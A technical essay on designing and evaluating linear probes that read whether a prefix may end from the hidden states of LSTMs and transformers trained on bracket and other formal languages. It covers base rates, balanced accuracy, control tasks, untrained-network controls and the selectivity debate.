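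Another language that Bhattamishra and colleagues tested is a better choice for these architectures. It consists of the strings over {0, 1, 2} whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0. All three symbols are always legal. To determine whether the string may end, a network has to track the most recent 0 or 1 through any number of 2s. Transformers with position information scored 100% at the training lengths and 68.7% on longer strings, while LSTMs scored 100% on both. The language is star-free, meaning that recognizing it requires no counting in cycles, and Sarrof and colleagues prove that Mamba-type models can handle every star-free language. If 2 makes up 90% of the symbols, an average of nine 2s separate the current position from the most recent 0 or 1, so the latest few tokens often don't reveal the label.

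*Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (Li and Cotterell, 2026) provides two easier candidate languages in which every symbol stays legal. One consists of strings that end in `ab`, and the other of strings that contain an `a` with a `b` somewhere after it. Li and Cotterell trained transformers without position information on strings of up to 40 symbols. The models were perfect on both languages up to length 500 when half of their attention heads could attend only to the previous token and the rest could attend to all earlier tokens.

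Each language has a drawback for probing. In the former, the last two tokens determine the label. In the latter, a complete string stays complete, so late positions nearly always have the label 1. Li and Cotterell's test also differs from a may-end probe because their models classified each string at an EOS token placed after it. A transformer might compute whether the string is complete only at that token, without representing completeness at each earlier position.

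| Language | A prefix is complete when | Does a -EOS model need to track this? | Suitable networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(k,m) | the stack is empty | yes, to predict closing brackets | LSTMs |
| aⁿbⁿ | the b's equal the a's in number | no, once the first b has appeared | LSTMs |
| Even number of a's | the count of a's is even | no, if the coin is fair | LSTMs |
| Last symbol other than 2 is a 0 | that condition holds | no, if symbols are independent | LSTMs, Mamba, transformers at training lengths |

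A sensible design is to train +EOS and -EOS models on a bracket language and on a language where every symbol is always legal. Both models should give high probe accuracy on the bracket language, which checks that the probe works. The other language tests whether training on endings raises probe accuracy.

A single language can also require a -EOS model to track one property of a complete string but not another. Take the Dyck-(k,m) strings with an even number of bracket pairs. The legal brackets at each point are the same as in the full Dyck-(k,m) language, because a string with an odd number of pairs can always add another pair. But a prefix is complete only if its stack is empty and it has an even number of pairs. A -EOS model needs to detect an empty stack, but it doesn't need to track whether the number of pairs is even, provided the sampling rule doesn't leak that number. Researchers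 could then train a separate probe for each property and compare required and unrequired information within the same hidden states.

### Why a flat boundary is likely

The choice of a linear probe also needs a justification, since a network could store the may-end label in a form that no flat boundary can separate. The main reason to expect a flat boundary is the model's output layer. The softmax function divides every token's exponentiated score by the same total, which cancels when two probabilities are compared:

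log [p(EOS) / p(x)] = (v_EOS − v_x)·h + (b_EOS − b_x)

The log-odds of EOS against any other token x are a linear function of the final hidden state h: (v_EOS − v_x) · h + b_EOS − b_x, where v_EOS and v_x are the two tokens' rows of the output matrix and the b's are constants.

For a +EOS model that has learned the even-count language, this guarantees that a perfect linear probe exists. Suppose strings stop with probability 1/2 at each even count. EOS then has probability 1/2 there and a has 1/4, so the log-odds of EOS against a are log 2, or about 0.7. At odd counts, a has probability close to 1/2. If EOS has 0.001, the log-odds are about −6.2. Any threshold between the two values defines a flat boundary that separates the labels. A perfect probe on this hidden state therefore shows nothing beyond what the model's EOS probabilities already show.

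Brackets are slightly more complicated. In the LSTM that Hewitt and colleagues built by hand, the cell c holds the whole stack, but the output gate passes only the top bracket into h. That bracket appears as a single entry with the value tanh(1), about 0.76, and an empty stack makes h all zeros. The EOS row of the output matrix has the entry −ζ everywhere, where ζ is a positive scale, and its constant is 0.38ζ. The EOS score is therefore:

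- 0.38ζ if the stack is empty
- 0.38ζ − 0.76ζ = −0.38ζ if it contains anything, whatever the depth or the type of bracket

With two types of bracket and the smallest scale the proof allows, EOS has a probability of about 0.31 when the stack is empty, 0.03 when it is partly filled and 0.07 when it is full. The first is above the proof's threshold of 1/6 and the other two are below it, as required.

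Here the EOS score alone supplies the flat boundary. Comparing it with the score for `(` would not work, because the two scores are equal both at an empty stack, where both tokens are legal, and at a full one, where neither is. Training fixes only the differences between scores, since adding the same amount to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. A trained +EOS model could therefore predict brackets correctly without an EOS score that separates the stacks this cleanly.

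A -EOS model has no EOS row, so any guarantee that a linear probe can succeed must come from the closing brackets. With one type of bracket, the log-odds of `)` against `(` are enough. In an accurate model, they are very low when the stack is empty and higher otherwise, so a linear boundary must separate the two cases in the final hidden states.

With two bracket types, the legal and illegal closing brackets each have their own log-odds against `(`. Suppose the stack is not full and the model gives illegal closing brackets log-odds of −5. Under the sampling rule, the legal closing bracket is twice as likely as `(`, so its log-odds are about 0.7.

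| Stack | `)` against `(` | `]` against `(` | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | −5 | −5 | −10 |
| `(` on top | 0.7 | −5 | −4.3 |
| `[` on top | −5 | 0.7 | −4.3 |

The sum is also a linear function of h, and a threshold of −7 separates the empty stack from non-empty ones. A linear probe could find this boundary even though the model has no concept of an ending.

The separation depends on the illegal brackets having similar log-odds everywhere, which training barely enforces. Moving an illegal bracket from −5 to −12 improves the loss by at most about a hundredth of a bit per token. Suppose that in some contexts the values are (0.7, −12) with `(` on top and (−12, 0.7) with `[` on top, while other contexts still match the table. The average of these two new points is (−5.65, −5.65), and the average of the two non-empty rows in the table is (−2.15, −2.15). The empty stack, at (−5, −5), lies on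 the line segment between these averages. If a flat boundary has all four non-empty points on one side, that whole segment is on the same side. So no flat boundary based on these two log-odds can isolate the empty stack, even though the model predicts brackets almost perfectly.

Accurate predictions guarantee that both log-odds are low at an empty stack and that at least one is higher elsewhere. Checking this takes two flat boundaries, or k of them for k types of bracket. A single flat boundary may still separate empty stacks from non-empty ones, because the hidden state has many more than two dimensions and other directions in it may distinguish them. The near-perfect probes on the 2020 -EOS models show that this happened in practice, but the output layer alone did not guarantee it.

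Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, tested how much linear readability depends on a linear output layer. They trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the usual output layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached only about 20%. In some other training runs, the model arranged the numbers in a circle and the linear probe succeeded too, so a model with a nonlinear output layer can learn linearly readable representations but doesn't have to.

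The same caution applies to the earlier layers of an ordinary transformer. The output layer reads only the final hidden state, after any last normalisation step, so these arguments guarantee nothing about the layers below. If a linear probe fails there, the label may still be present in a nonlinear form that later layers make linear.

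## Training the probe and judging its accuracy

Once a study has a language and a label, training the probe takes six steps:

1. Train the language model, check its predictions on new strings and freeze its weights.
2. Run the model over valid strings and store the hidden state after each token, with the may-end label of the prefix that ends there.
3. Divide the strings into training, validation and test sets.
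4. Fit a regularised logistic regression to the training set.
5. Use the validation set to choose the layer, the strength of the regularisation and the threshold.
6. Score the probe once on the test set.

The check in step 1 matters because a probe can fail because the model never learned the language. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, found that small transformers could not fit even their training data on Parity, the even-count language. We could learn nothing about EOS training from a probe that failed on one of those models.

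### Splitting by string

All the hidden states from a given string must go in the same set, either training or test, because they resemble each other. If a researcher instead splits the tokens at random, nearly every test state has close neighbours from its own string in the training set, and the test score overstates how well the probe would do on a new string.

Splitting the data by string still leaves a smaller leak between the training and test sets. A frozen model always produces the same hidden state for the same prefix, so two strings that begin with the same tokens have identical states at those positions. Among 10,000 strings from the 2020 sampler with m = 4, most prefixes of up to about ten tokens occur more than once. These prefixes cover about a tenth of the positions in a 100-token string, but they could cover nearly all the positions in a dataset of short strings. Dropping every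 test position whose prefix also occurs in the training set removes this leak.

Padding can also distort the score. Researchers often add dummy tokens to bring the strings in a batch to the same length, and a probe can easily learn to answer 0 on all of them. *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) counted only the real tokens.

### Fitting the classifier

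Logistic regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where y is the may-end label, p is the probe's estimated probability that y is 1, and the sum runs over the training positions. The last term is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Without it, the problem has no solution when a flat boundary separates the labels perfectly, because doubling w and b always brings p closer to the labels. The weights would grow until the software gave up.

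Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. They split 1,000 bracket strings 80/20 and took at most 128 tokens from each string, which stops a few long strings from dominating the fit. They used logistic regression with C = 1 to identify the bracket on top of the stack. (C is the inverse of λ in common software, so a larger C means a weaker penalty.) They did not rescale the hidden units, so the penalty falls most heavily on units with a small range, which need large weights to have any effect.

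The probe outputs 1 when p exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 1/2 gives the highest accuracy if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 30% of the positions with p = 0.3 are labeled 1. A program that uses the probe to end strings may need a much higher threshold, because a single incorrect 1 produces an illegal ending.

Some studies train a probe for depth instead. Singh's probe computes a separate linear score for each possible depth and picks the highest, so with one type of bracket, "depth zero" is the may-end label. This probe is more powerful than a two-class one because it assigns a hidden state to depth zero only if the zero score is higher than every other score, and each comparison is a separate flat boundary. It could therefore isolate an empty-stack cluster that lies between the other clusters, which no single flat boundary can do. When a study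 derives the may-end label from a depth probe, its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of linear separability than the same accuracy from a two-class probe.

### Which hidden state to use

A probe can read either of an LSTM's two vectors, the cell c or the output h. Newman and colleagues refer only to the model's hidden state, which normally means h. In the LSTM that Hewitt and colleagues built by hand, either vector would work. The entries of c add up to the stack's depth, so the stack is empty when the sum is below 1/2. In h, only the top bracket has a non-zero entry, so any non-zero sum means that a bracket is open. A linear probe can also read the depth from h by weighting each entry by its slot's position in the stack.

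A trained LSTM may also keep information in c that its output gate blocks from h until a later position. If a probe fails on h and succeeds on c, the network has stored the label but isn't passing it to the output layer at that position. Showing that the network has lost the label therefore requires a probe on both vectors together. A probe meant for comparison with the model's EOS probability should use h, because the output layer reads only h.

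In a transformer, researchers must choose which layer to probe, and the best layer can differ between training runs. Sharma and colleagues trained two-layer models on Dyck-(20,10). In most runs, the second layer located the bracket to be closed, but in one run the first layer did this, with similar accuracy on the task. Choosing the layer with the best test score inflates the result, because the highest of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by luck. The layer should instead be chosen by its validation score, and a plot of the scores for every layer shows readers how much the choice affected the result.

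Sometimes no layer holds the information at the position being probed. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested whether Code Llama 13B keeps track of objects that a text moves between boxes. They trained separate linear probes for each layer on the last token before the answer. Probes for whether an object was in the box the question asked about reached almost 0.9, where chance was about 0.5. Probes for which box held each object stayed below 0.3, where chance was about 0.12. The model seems to have gathered the contents of one box when asked about it, without keeping a record of all the boxes. A transformer might likewise never compute the may-end label if none of its predictions depend on it.

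### Fitting on short strings or refitting on long ones

On out-of-domain lengths, a researcher can apply a probe fitted on short strings without changing it, which tests whether the same boundary still works. Refitting the probe on long strings tests only whether some linear boundary works.

When the probe is tested unchanged on the long strings, its threshold and any averages used to rescale the hidden units must also stay fixed, because recomputing them on those strings would partly refit the probe.

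If the unchanged probe fails and the refitted one succeeds, the label is still linearly readable but the hidden states have moved. If both fail, the label is no longer linearly readable. If refitting only the constant b restores the accuracy, the direction w still works and the states have only shifted along it.

Sharma and colleagues fitted a linear regression to predict depth on strings of up to 64 tokens, then applied it unchanged to strings of at least 128. The correlation between predicted and true depth fell from 0.67 to 0.18. R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, fell from 0.44 to −2.20. The squared error on the long strings was therefore 3.2 times that of always guessing their average depth. Stronger regularisation did not bring R² above zero.

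The language model, trained on strings up to 512 tokens long, still matched distant brackets with at least 99.4% accuracy on the long test strings. An unchanged probe's score can therefore drop because of the probe alone, so researchers need to measure the model's own accuracy on the same strings to tell whether the model also got worse.

In the same models, the probe for the bracket on top of the stack scored 1.000 on short, long and deep strings. How well a probe transfers evidently depends on which property it is trained to predict. The may-end label is related to both stack depth and the top bracket, because an empty stack has depth zero and no top bracket. Neither result therefore predicts how a may-end probe would transfer.

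The 2020 paper does not state which test produced its out-of-domain scores. A refitted probe can set w to zero and b to a negative number, which makes it predict 0 everywhere. Its accuracy should therefore never fall much below that of a constant 0 prediction, however disordered the hidden states are.

### The base rate in the 2020 experiment

The score for always answering "cannot end" is one minus the base rate. For the 2020 strings, the sampling rule determines the base rate.

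Assume that the sampler forbids a string to end before the minimum length. Until then, the depth follows a random walk between 0 and m. Let q₀ be the long-run share of positions at depth 0, and q₁ the share at depth 1. The walk must step from 0 to 1 as often as it steps back. Every visit to 0 leads to 1, and half the visits to 1 lead to 0, so

q₀ = q₁/2

The same argument gives every depth from 1 to m − 1 a share of 2q₀, and depth m a share of q₀. The shares add up to 1:

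q₀ + (m − 1) × 2q₀ + q₀ = 2m × q₀ = 1

The base rate is therefore 1/(2m). The stack is always empty at the start and end of each string, which changes the base rate by at most about 0.2 percentage points at the test lengths. The table shows the resulting baseline next to the published out-of-domain accuracies.

| Depth limit m | Base rate (calculated) | Always "cannot end" | +EOS probe | -EOS probe |
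|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.5% | 0.875 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 8.3% | 0.917 | 0.95 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 6.25% | 0.938 | 0.97 | 1.0 |

At m = 4, the baseline makes 125 errors per 1,000 tokens and the +EOS probe makes 100, a reduction of only a fifth. The reduction is about 40% at m = 6 and about half at m = 8. Much of the apparent improvement in the +EOS probe's accuracy with m, from 0.90 to 0.97, comes from the falling base rate. The -EOS probe removes 36% of the baseline's errors at m = 4 and nearly all of them at m = 6 and m = 8. At those two depths, the +EOS and -EOS models therefore differ much more than the accuracy gaps of 0.05 and 0.03 suggest.

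If Newman and colleagues fitted the probe on short strings, the +EOS result at m = 4 is even weaker. The first 116 tokens of a 1,000-token test string are within the training range, where the probe was almost perfect. Its average of 0.90 over the whole string then implies an accuracy of about 0.887 on the rest, against a baseline of 0.875.

The same arithmetic exposes a common bug, in which a program pairs each label with the hidden state from one token too early. At m = 4, the depth is 1 at a quarter of positions, and from there the next token empties the stack half the time. No probe can predict when this will happen, so its accuracy can't exceed 0.875. Without the baseline for comparison, that might look like a good result.

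All of these figures depend on how the sampler enforces the minimum length. The paper describes truncating the distribution by length. Taken literally, this means rejection sampling, where strings could end at any empty stack and the researchers discarded those that were too short. Each return to an empty stack would then halve a string's chance of continuing, so the long strings that survived would rarely have returned to one. In long strings, empty stacks would make up only about 3.8%, 1.4% and 0.7% of positions for the three depth limits. The baselines would rise to about 0.96, 0.99 and 0.99, above all three +EOS scores and the -EOS score at m = 4.

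Rejection sampling is very unlikely for the test strings, because fewer than one in 10²⁰ samples would have reached the required length. It was feasible for the training strings, where about one in 270 would have qualified at m = 4, but the lowest achievable perplexity on rejection-sampled training strings would be about 2.34. The -EOS model scored 2.38, which is the optimum for strings from a sampler that forbids early endings, although a slightly imperfect model could also have scored 2.38 on rejection-sampled strings. The code released by Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) for their earlier bracket experiments includes a minimum-length setting, but its documentation does not explain how the sampler enforces it. The 1/(2m) base rate is therefore the best estimate available, and anyone repeating the experiment should count the labels directly.

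### Missed endings and false alarms

An accuracy of 0.90 can describe very different probes. Call the share of legal endings that the probe finds its hit rate, and the share of other positions that it wrongly marks as endings its false-alarm rate. With a base rate of 12.5%,

accuracy = 0.125 × hit rate + 0.875 × (1 − false-alarm rate)

Setting the accuracy to 0.90 and rearranging gives

hit rate = 0.2 + 7 × false-alarm rate

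A probe with no false alarms finds only 20% of the endings. A probe that finds all of them has a false-alarm rate of 11.4%. The published figure fits both of these and everything in between. On a string of 1,000 tokens, the two extremes look like this:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Legal endings found | 25 of 125 | 125 of 125 |
| False alarms | 0 of 875 | 100 of 875 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
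| Balanced accuracy | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Share of its "may end" answers that are right | 100% | 56% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate and the share of other positions that the probe gets right. A probe that always gives the same answer scores 0.5 whatever the base rate, so scores for different depth limits can be compared. If the probabilities are well calibrated, balanced accuracy is highest when the threshold equals the base rate. At m = 4 that threshold is 0.125, so the probe should answer 1 whenever p exceeds 0.125.

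But a probe with high balanced accuracy isn't necessarily safe for deciding when to stop. Suppose a program ends each string the first time the probe outputs 1. Probe A would never end a string illegally, but it would miss four in five positions where the string could legally end, and would stop after about 40 tokens on average. Probe B would end about 38% of strings illegally if its false alarms were spread evenly and independently. Positions where the string may not end outnumber those where it may by seven to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces many errors.

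A researcher can also measure how well the probe ranks positions without choosing a threshold, usually with the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen legal ending receives a higher p than a randomly chosen other position, and it is 0.5 for a probe that can't tell them apart. If the area stays high on long strings while accuracy falls sharply, the probe's direction still separates legal endings from other positions, but its threshold is wrong for those strings.

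Another option is to score only the positions where the answer is in doubt. Tang and colleagues' labels were far more skewed than those in the bracket study. No box held more than three of the 100 possible objects, so always answering "not present" would have been right at least 97% of the time. They therefore also reported accuracy on only the objects that the text had mentioned, and the scores quoted above use this measure.

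For brackets, the equivalent is leaving out positions just after an opening bracket, where the stack is never empty. The stack is empty at 1/m of the remaining positions, or 25% at m = 4, so the constant answer scores 0.75. If the probe with 0.90 overall accuracy made all its errors on these remaining positions, it would score 0.80 on them.

### Errors per string

Longer strings give a probe more chances to make an error. At m = 8, an accuracy of 0.97 means about 108 errors per 3,600-token string. If errors were independent, the chance of a string with no errors would be 0.97³⁶⁰⁰, which is less than one in 10⁴⁷. For half of such strings to have no errors, the accuracy per token would have to be about 99.98%.

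Real errors may cluster in a few strings. The average would also be 0.97 if the probe were perfect on nine strings in ten and scored 0.70 on the tenth. A program could safely use the nine perfect strings, but it couldn't rely on any string if the errors were spread evenly. Accuracy per token is the same in both cases, so researchers have to count the error-free strings separately.

Singh reports two accuracy measures for a model that predicts which brackets may come next. Positional accuracy is the share of positions where the predicted set is right, and sequential accuracy is the share of strings where it is right at every position. When Singh altered the model's hidden states, positional accuracy fell moderately, while sequential accuracy fell to nearly zero.

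The stricter measure also relates to deciding whether a string belongs to a formal language. Altabaa and colleagues train transformers to predict every legal next token, with the end symbol legal only at depth zero. Correct predictions at every position are enough to decide whether the string belongs to the language, but a single wrong one can lead to accepting an illegal string or rejecting a legal one.

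Accuracy averaged over positions can also hide where in a string the errors occur. Sharma and colleagues trained a probe to identify the top bracket, and it was nearly 100% accurate through most of each string but 97.1% accurate at the end. The end is the only position whose may-end label is always 1, so a may-end probe with a similar pattern of errors would miss some of the most important cases while its overall accuracy fell only slightly.

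### What to report

A study of a may-end probe should give readers enough to reconstruct these comparisons:

- the base rate in each test set, counted from the labels, and the score for always answering 0
- the numbers of hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections, from which readers can calculate accuracy, balanced accuracy and other scores
- the share of strings with no errors, and the share where the probe's first "may end" answer is legal
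- accuracy by position in the string and by depth, with positions beyond the training lengths shown separately
- the lengths used to fit the probe, and on long strings the scores of both an unchanged and a refitted probe
- the vector or layer used, the regularisation and the threshold, with the method for choosing each
- the score for each training run of the language model, as well as the median

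Counting false alarms by depth shows what kind of mistake the probe makes. At m = 4, a quarter of all positions have depth 1. If all of Probe B's false alarms fell there, it would be wrong at 40% of those positions and right everywhere else, so its only problem would be distinguishing one open bracket from none. False alarms at every depth would suggest a more general problem in the hidden states.

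Reporting separate scores for each training run matters more than using a very large test set. The 2020 test sets had 10,000 strings each, so random variation between strings would barely affect the averages. With only five training runs, one unusual model could affect the results, and the median alone doesn't show whether the other four runs agreed. To estimate the error margin for a single run, a researcher should resample whole strings, because errors at neighbouring tokens are rarely independent.

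## Controls for surface cues and easy separability

A probe can beat the base rate on new strings in every training run without showing that the network learned where strings may end. The probe may rely on cues that merely accompany a legal ending, or on information that an untrained network of the same shape would also preserve. A large probe may learn the task by itself. When a hidden state has many dimensions, a flat boundary can also separate almost any compact group of points from the rest. Each of these explanations needs its own control.

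### Position and recent tokens

In a bracket language, the stack can be empty only after an even number of tokens, and only if the latest token is a closing bracket. To find out how much of the probe's accuracy these two cues explain, a researcher can fit the same logistic regression to the cues instead of the hidden states.

For the 2020 strings, the answer follows from the sampling rule without an experiment, again assuming that the sampler forbids early endings. Both conditions hold at a quarter of all positions, where the depth is equally likely to be 0, 2, 4 and so on up to m − 2. The stack is therefore empty at these positions with probability 2/m.

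| Depth limit m | Chance of an empty stack when both cues are present | Best accuracy from the cues | Best balanced accuracy from the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 0.875 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 33% | 0.917 | 0.91 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.938 | 0.90 |

The accuracies are the same as for always answering "cannot end", but the balanced accuracies are high. A balanced accuracy of 0.93 at m = 4 alone is not evidence that the model tracks its stack. The control therefore has to use the same measure as the probe.

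At m = 4, checking one more token makes a large difference. When both cues are present, the stack is empty three-quarters of the time if the token two places before the latest one is also a closing bracket, but only a quarter of the time if it is an opening bracket. A classifier that answers "may end" only when both cues are present and that token is a closing bracket scores 0.94. It uses three yes/no inputs and no record of the stack, yet it beats both out-of-domain probe scores that Newman and colleagues reported at m = 4 (0.90 and 0.92). Their probes may not have used these cues, but a probe could have reached those scores without any information about the stack. The same rule does no better than the constant answer at m = 6 or m = 8, so it can't explain the -EOS models' scores of 1.0 there.

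These figures depend on the sampler. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) samples an opening bracket with an adjustable probability q, except at depth zero and at the maximum depth. With q = 0.3 and m = 4, the stack is empty more often, and position and the latest token alone give an accuracy of about 0.95, compared with 0.70 for always giving the same answer.

The simplest remedy is to score the probe only at even positions that follow a closing bracket. Neither cue varies there, so a probe that relies only on them can do no better than a constant guess, which scores 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75 for the three depth limits.

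Position can also help in less obvious ways, because the stack is more often empty near the start of a string and always empty at the end. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a suitable control for probes that predict success or failure from hidden states in a model's written reasoning. The researchers shuffled the real labels among hidden states at the same position, which preserved the success rate at every position but broke any other link between state and label. All 50 probes ranked states better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, and the area under the ROC curve was higher by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other. For brackets, one could shuffle labels among strings that share both position and latest token.

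### Untrained networks

The hidden states of an untrained network with random weights still carry information about the tokens it has read, so a probe may be able to recover the label from them.

Depth is especially prone to this problem. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) points out that a linear probe can easily read depth from any representation that contains counts of the opening and closing brackets. An untrained transformer may come close to having such a representation. If its attention is spread roughly evenly over the prefix, each position receives an average of the vectors for all tokens so far. Along a suitable direction, that average equals the depth divided by the number of tokens. In strings of up to 50 tokens, this value is zero when the stack is empty and at least 1/50 otherwise, so a linear boundary could separate the two cases before any training. An untrained LSTM is more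 likely to retain a fading trace of the latest tokens, which could still supply surface cues.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard analysis found apparent responses to emotional scenes in a dead fish. In the paper's equivalent for language models, a probe on BERT, a transformer, with fully random weights predicted whether film reviews were positive more accurately than guessing, on a set of 300 reviews. The paper recommends comparing a trained network with randomised networks of the same architecture, because an effect well above chance can still be unremarkable for a network with random weights. In the paper's probing tests, this comparison removed some false discoveries and substantially shrank other effects.

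In a may-end study, the researcher should fit a new probe to each of several untrained networks, since a single random network might be unusually good or bad. This control is most useful in a language where every symbol is always legal, such as the strings with an even number of a's, because the score on untrained networks then shows how much of the -EOS model's score the architecture alone could provide.

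### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task tests how much a probe can learn by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed for parts of speech in ELMo, a recurrent language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the control task.

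| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 points |

The large nonlinear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so it used its extra capacity almost entirely for memorising. Shrinking the hidden layer restored much of the selectivity and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't reliably help.

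Hewitt and Liang also used selectivity to compare trained and untrained representations, which differed little in probe accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors, and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Selectivity was 20.6 points on the untrained network and 31.4 on the second layer, where word identity was harder to read. They concluded that the probe on the trained layer must have relied on something other than word identity.

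The method doesn't carry over directly to brackets. Dyck-(2,4) has only four tokens, so a probe that can identify the latest token can memorise a random label for each one. Control accuracy would be close to 100%, and selectivity would be zero or negative however well the model tracked its stack. Giving every position its own random label doesn't work either, because no probe can predict fresh random labels on new strings. Control accuracy then drops to that of a constant guess, and selectivity only repeats the comparison with the base rate.

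High selectivity doesn't rule out surface cues either, because a probe that used only position and recent tokens would also do much better on the real may-end labels than on arbitrary ones. Barez and colleagues, however, say high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

### Thirty-one clusters in twenty dimensions

A linear probe on a 20-unit LSTM has 21 adjustable numbers, too few to memorise many thousands of positions, but it doesn't have to memorise them if the hidden states form clusters. Dyck-(2,4) has 31 stack states, and each had its own cluster in the 2020 plots. If the clusters are tight, the probe has to separate one point from 30 others in 20 dimensions.

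A flat boundary can usually separate one point from the rest easily. Suppose the 31 points were drawn at random from a bell-shaped cloud. In 20 dimensions, a typical point lies about √20 ≈ 4.5 standard deviations from the centre. The other 30 points rarely lie more than two or three standard deviations out along the line from the centre to that point, so a flat boundary across the line at 3.5 would separate it from them. The same holds at m = 8, with 511 stack states in 40 dimensions, where the typical distance is 6.3 and the furthest other point along the line is at about 3.

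At m = 4, even arbitrary groupings of clusters are usually linearly separable. Cover's counting theorem implies that about 98% of the ways to divide 31 points in 20 dimensions into two groups are linearly separable, provided that no hyperplane contains more than 20 of the points. At m = 6 and m = 8, there are far more states per dimension, and almost none of the possible divisions are separable.

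Real hidden states form clusters with some width rather than random points, and two directions captured more than 60% of the variance at m = 4, so the usable number of dimensions is probably well below 20. How easily a stack state can be isolated therefore has to be measured.

A matching control would be to train a separate probe of the same kind for each of the other stack states, such as `(`, `[` and `([`. Newman and colleagues did not run this control. If these probes do as well as the may-end probe, the hidden states are organised by stack state and the empty stack is one cluster among many. The model would still have learned to track its stack, but the may-end probe's success would not be evidence that the model treats legal endings differently from other states.

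The empty stack is best compared with the two stacks that hold a single bracket. Under the sampling rule, each of the three occurs at 1/(2m) of positions, so their accuracies have the same baseline. Deeper states are rarer and need balanced accuracy. The comparison should also cover out-of-domain lengths, where the empty stack might remain separable after other states have become hard to tell apart.

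The control probes could succeed or fail. In the LSTM that Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues built by hand in 2020, the output h encodes only the stack's depth and top bracket. No probe on h can tell the stacks `([` and `[[` apart, because they produce identical outputs. Of the 31 states, only the empty stack and the two single-bracket stacks have unique outputs, so probes for the other 28 would fail.

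A control task could also assign a random label to each stack state instead of each word. With a depth limit of m = 4, a linear probe could probably learn most such labellings, leaving little selectivity, but at m = 8 it would fail on nearly all of them. Selectivity would then rise with m for purely geometric reasons, so comparing it across depth limits would be misleading.

### Depth probes on transformers

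Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025), in *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, combined a control task with a check on a network whose algorithm they knew. They studied Dyck-1 and the shuffle languages with two, four and six independently balanced types of bracket. They trained transformers with one layer, four attention heads and 32-dimensional embeddings to predict the set of legal next symbols at every position.

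Tiwari and colleagues trained a separate probe for each type of bracket to predict its depth, meaning how many brackets of that type were open. The probes ranged from linear classifiers to six-layer networks. The researchers fitted them on 8,000 samples of 2 to 50 tokens from the language model's own training data and validated them on another 2,000. Even the linear probes were highly accurate, while probes trained on randomised depths scored close to chance. The researchers took this as strong evidence that the models contain counters.

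The randomised labels provide weaker support than they seem to. If the shuffling gave each position an unrelated depth, even a probe with very high capacity would score near chance on the validation samples. The result shows that the real depths are related to the hidden states, but not whether training created that relation. Probing an untrained transformer would have tested this, but the paper reports no such probe. Jiang's point about token counts suggests that its score might have been substantial.

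Accuracy was higher for the shuffle languages than for Dyck-1 and rose with the number of bracket types. Tiwari and colleagues suggest this is because each counter changes less often when there are more types, about once every six tokens with six types. A higher base rate of low counts may be another reason. When six types share a string of at most 50 tokens, each counter gets about eight tokens and rarely climbs high, so a probe that always guesses a low number would be right more often than on Dyck-1.

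Their other check used Tracr, a tool that converts a program into the weights of a transformer. The program reads a Dyck-1 string and marks each prefix as balanced, legal but unbalanced, or illegal. For legal prefixes, the distinction between balanced and unbalanced is the may-end label. The same probing method recovered the depth from the compiled network, as expected. This positive control shows that the method can find a counter that is present, but not that it would find none in a network without one.

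The training task limits what these probes can show about endings, because the models had already learned whether each count was zero by learning which closing brackets were legal. The word "stack" in the title also claims more than the evidence supports. As Jiang notes, the prefixes `([` and `[(` need different stacks but have the same depth, and the shuffle languages never require a model to remember the order. Tiwari and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether the models use these counters, which only interventions could establish.

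### The dispute over selectivity

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be weak. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label T and a representation R:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains given the representation. A probe's average prediction error in bits is never lower than H(T | R), so the probe with the smallest error gives the best estimate of H(T | R), however large the probe is. On this view, Hewitt and Liang pose a false dichotomy when they ask whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task.

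Pimentel and colleagues accept that, by this argument, if every input has a different representation, the representations contain exactly as much information about the label as the raw input. At m = 4, the may-end label has 0.54 bits of uncertainty per position. An untrained LSTM that gives every prefix its own hidden state, however tangled, contains all of that information. Its presence is therefore trivial, and what matters is how easily a classifier can extract it. Pimentel and colleagues recommend that researchers define ease of extraction more rigorously, but don't attempt it themselves.

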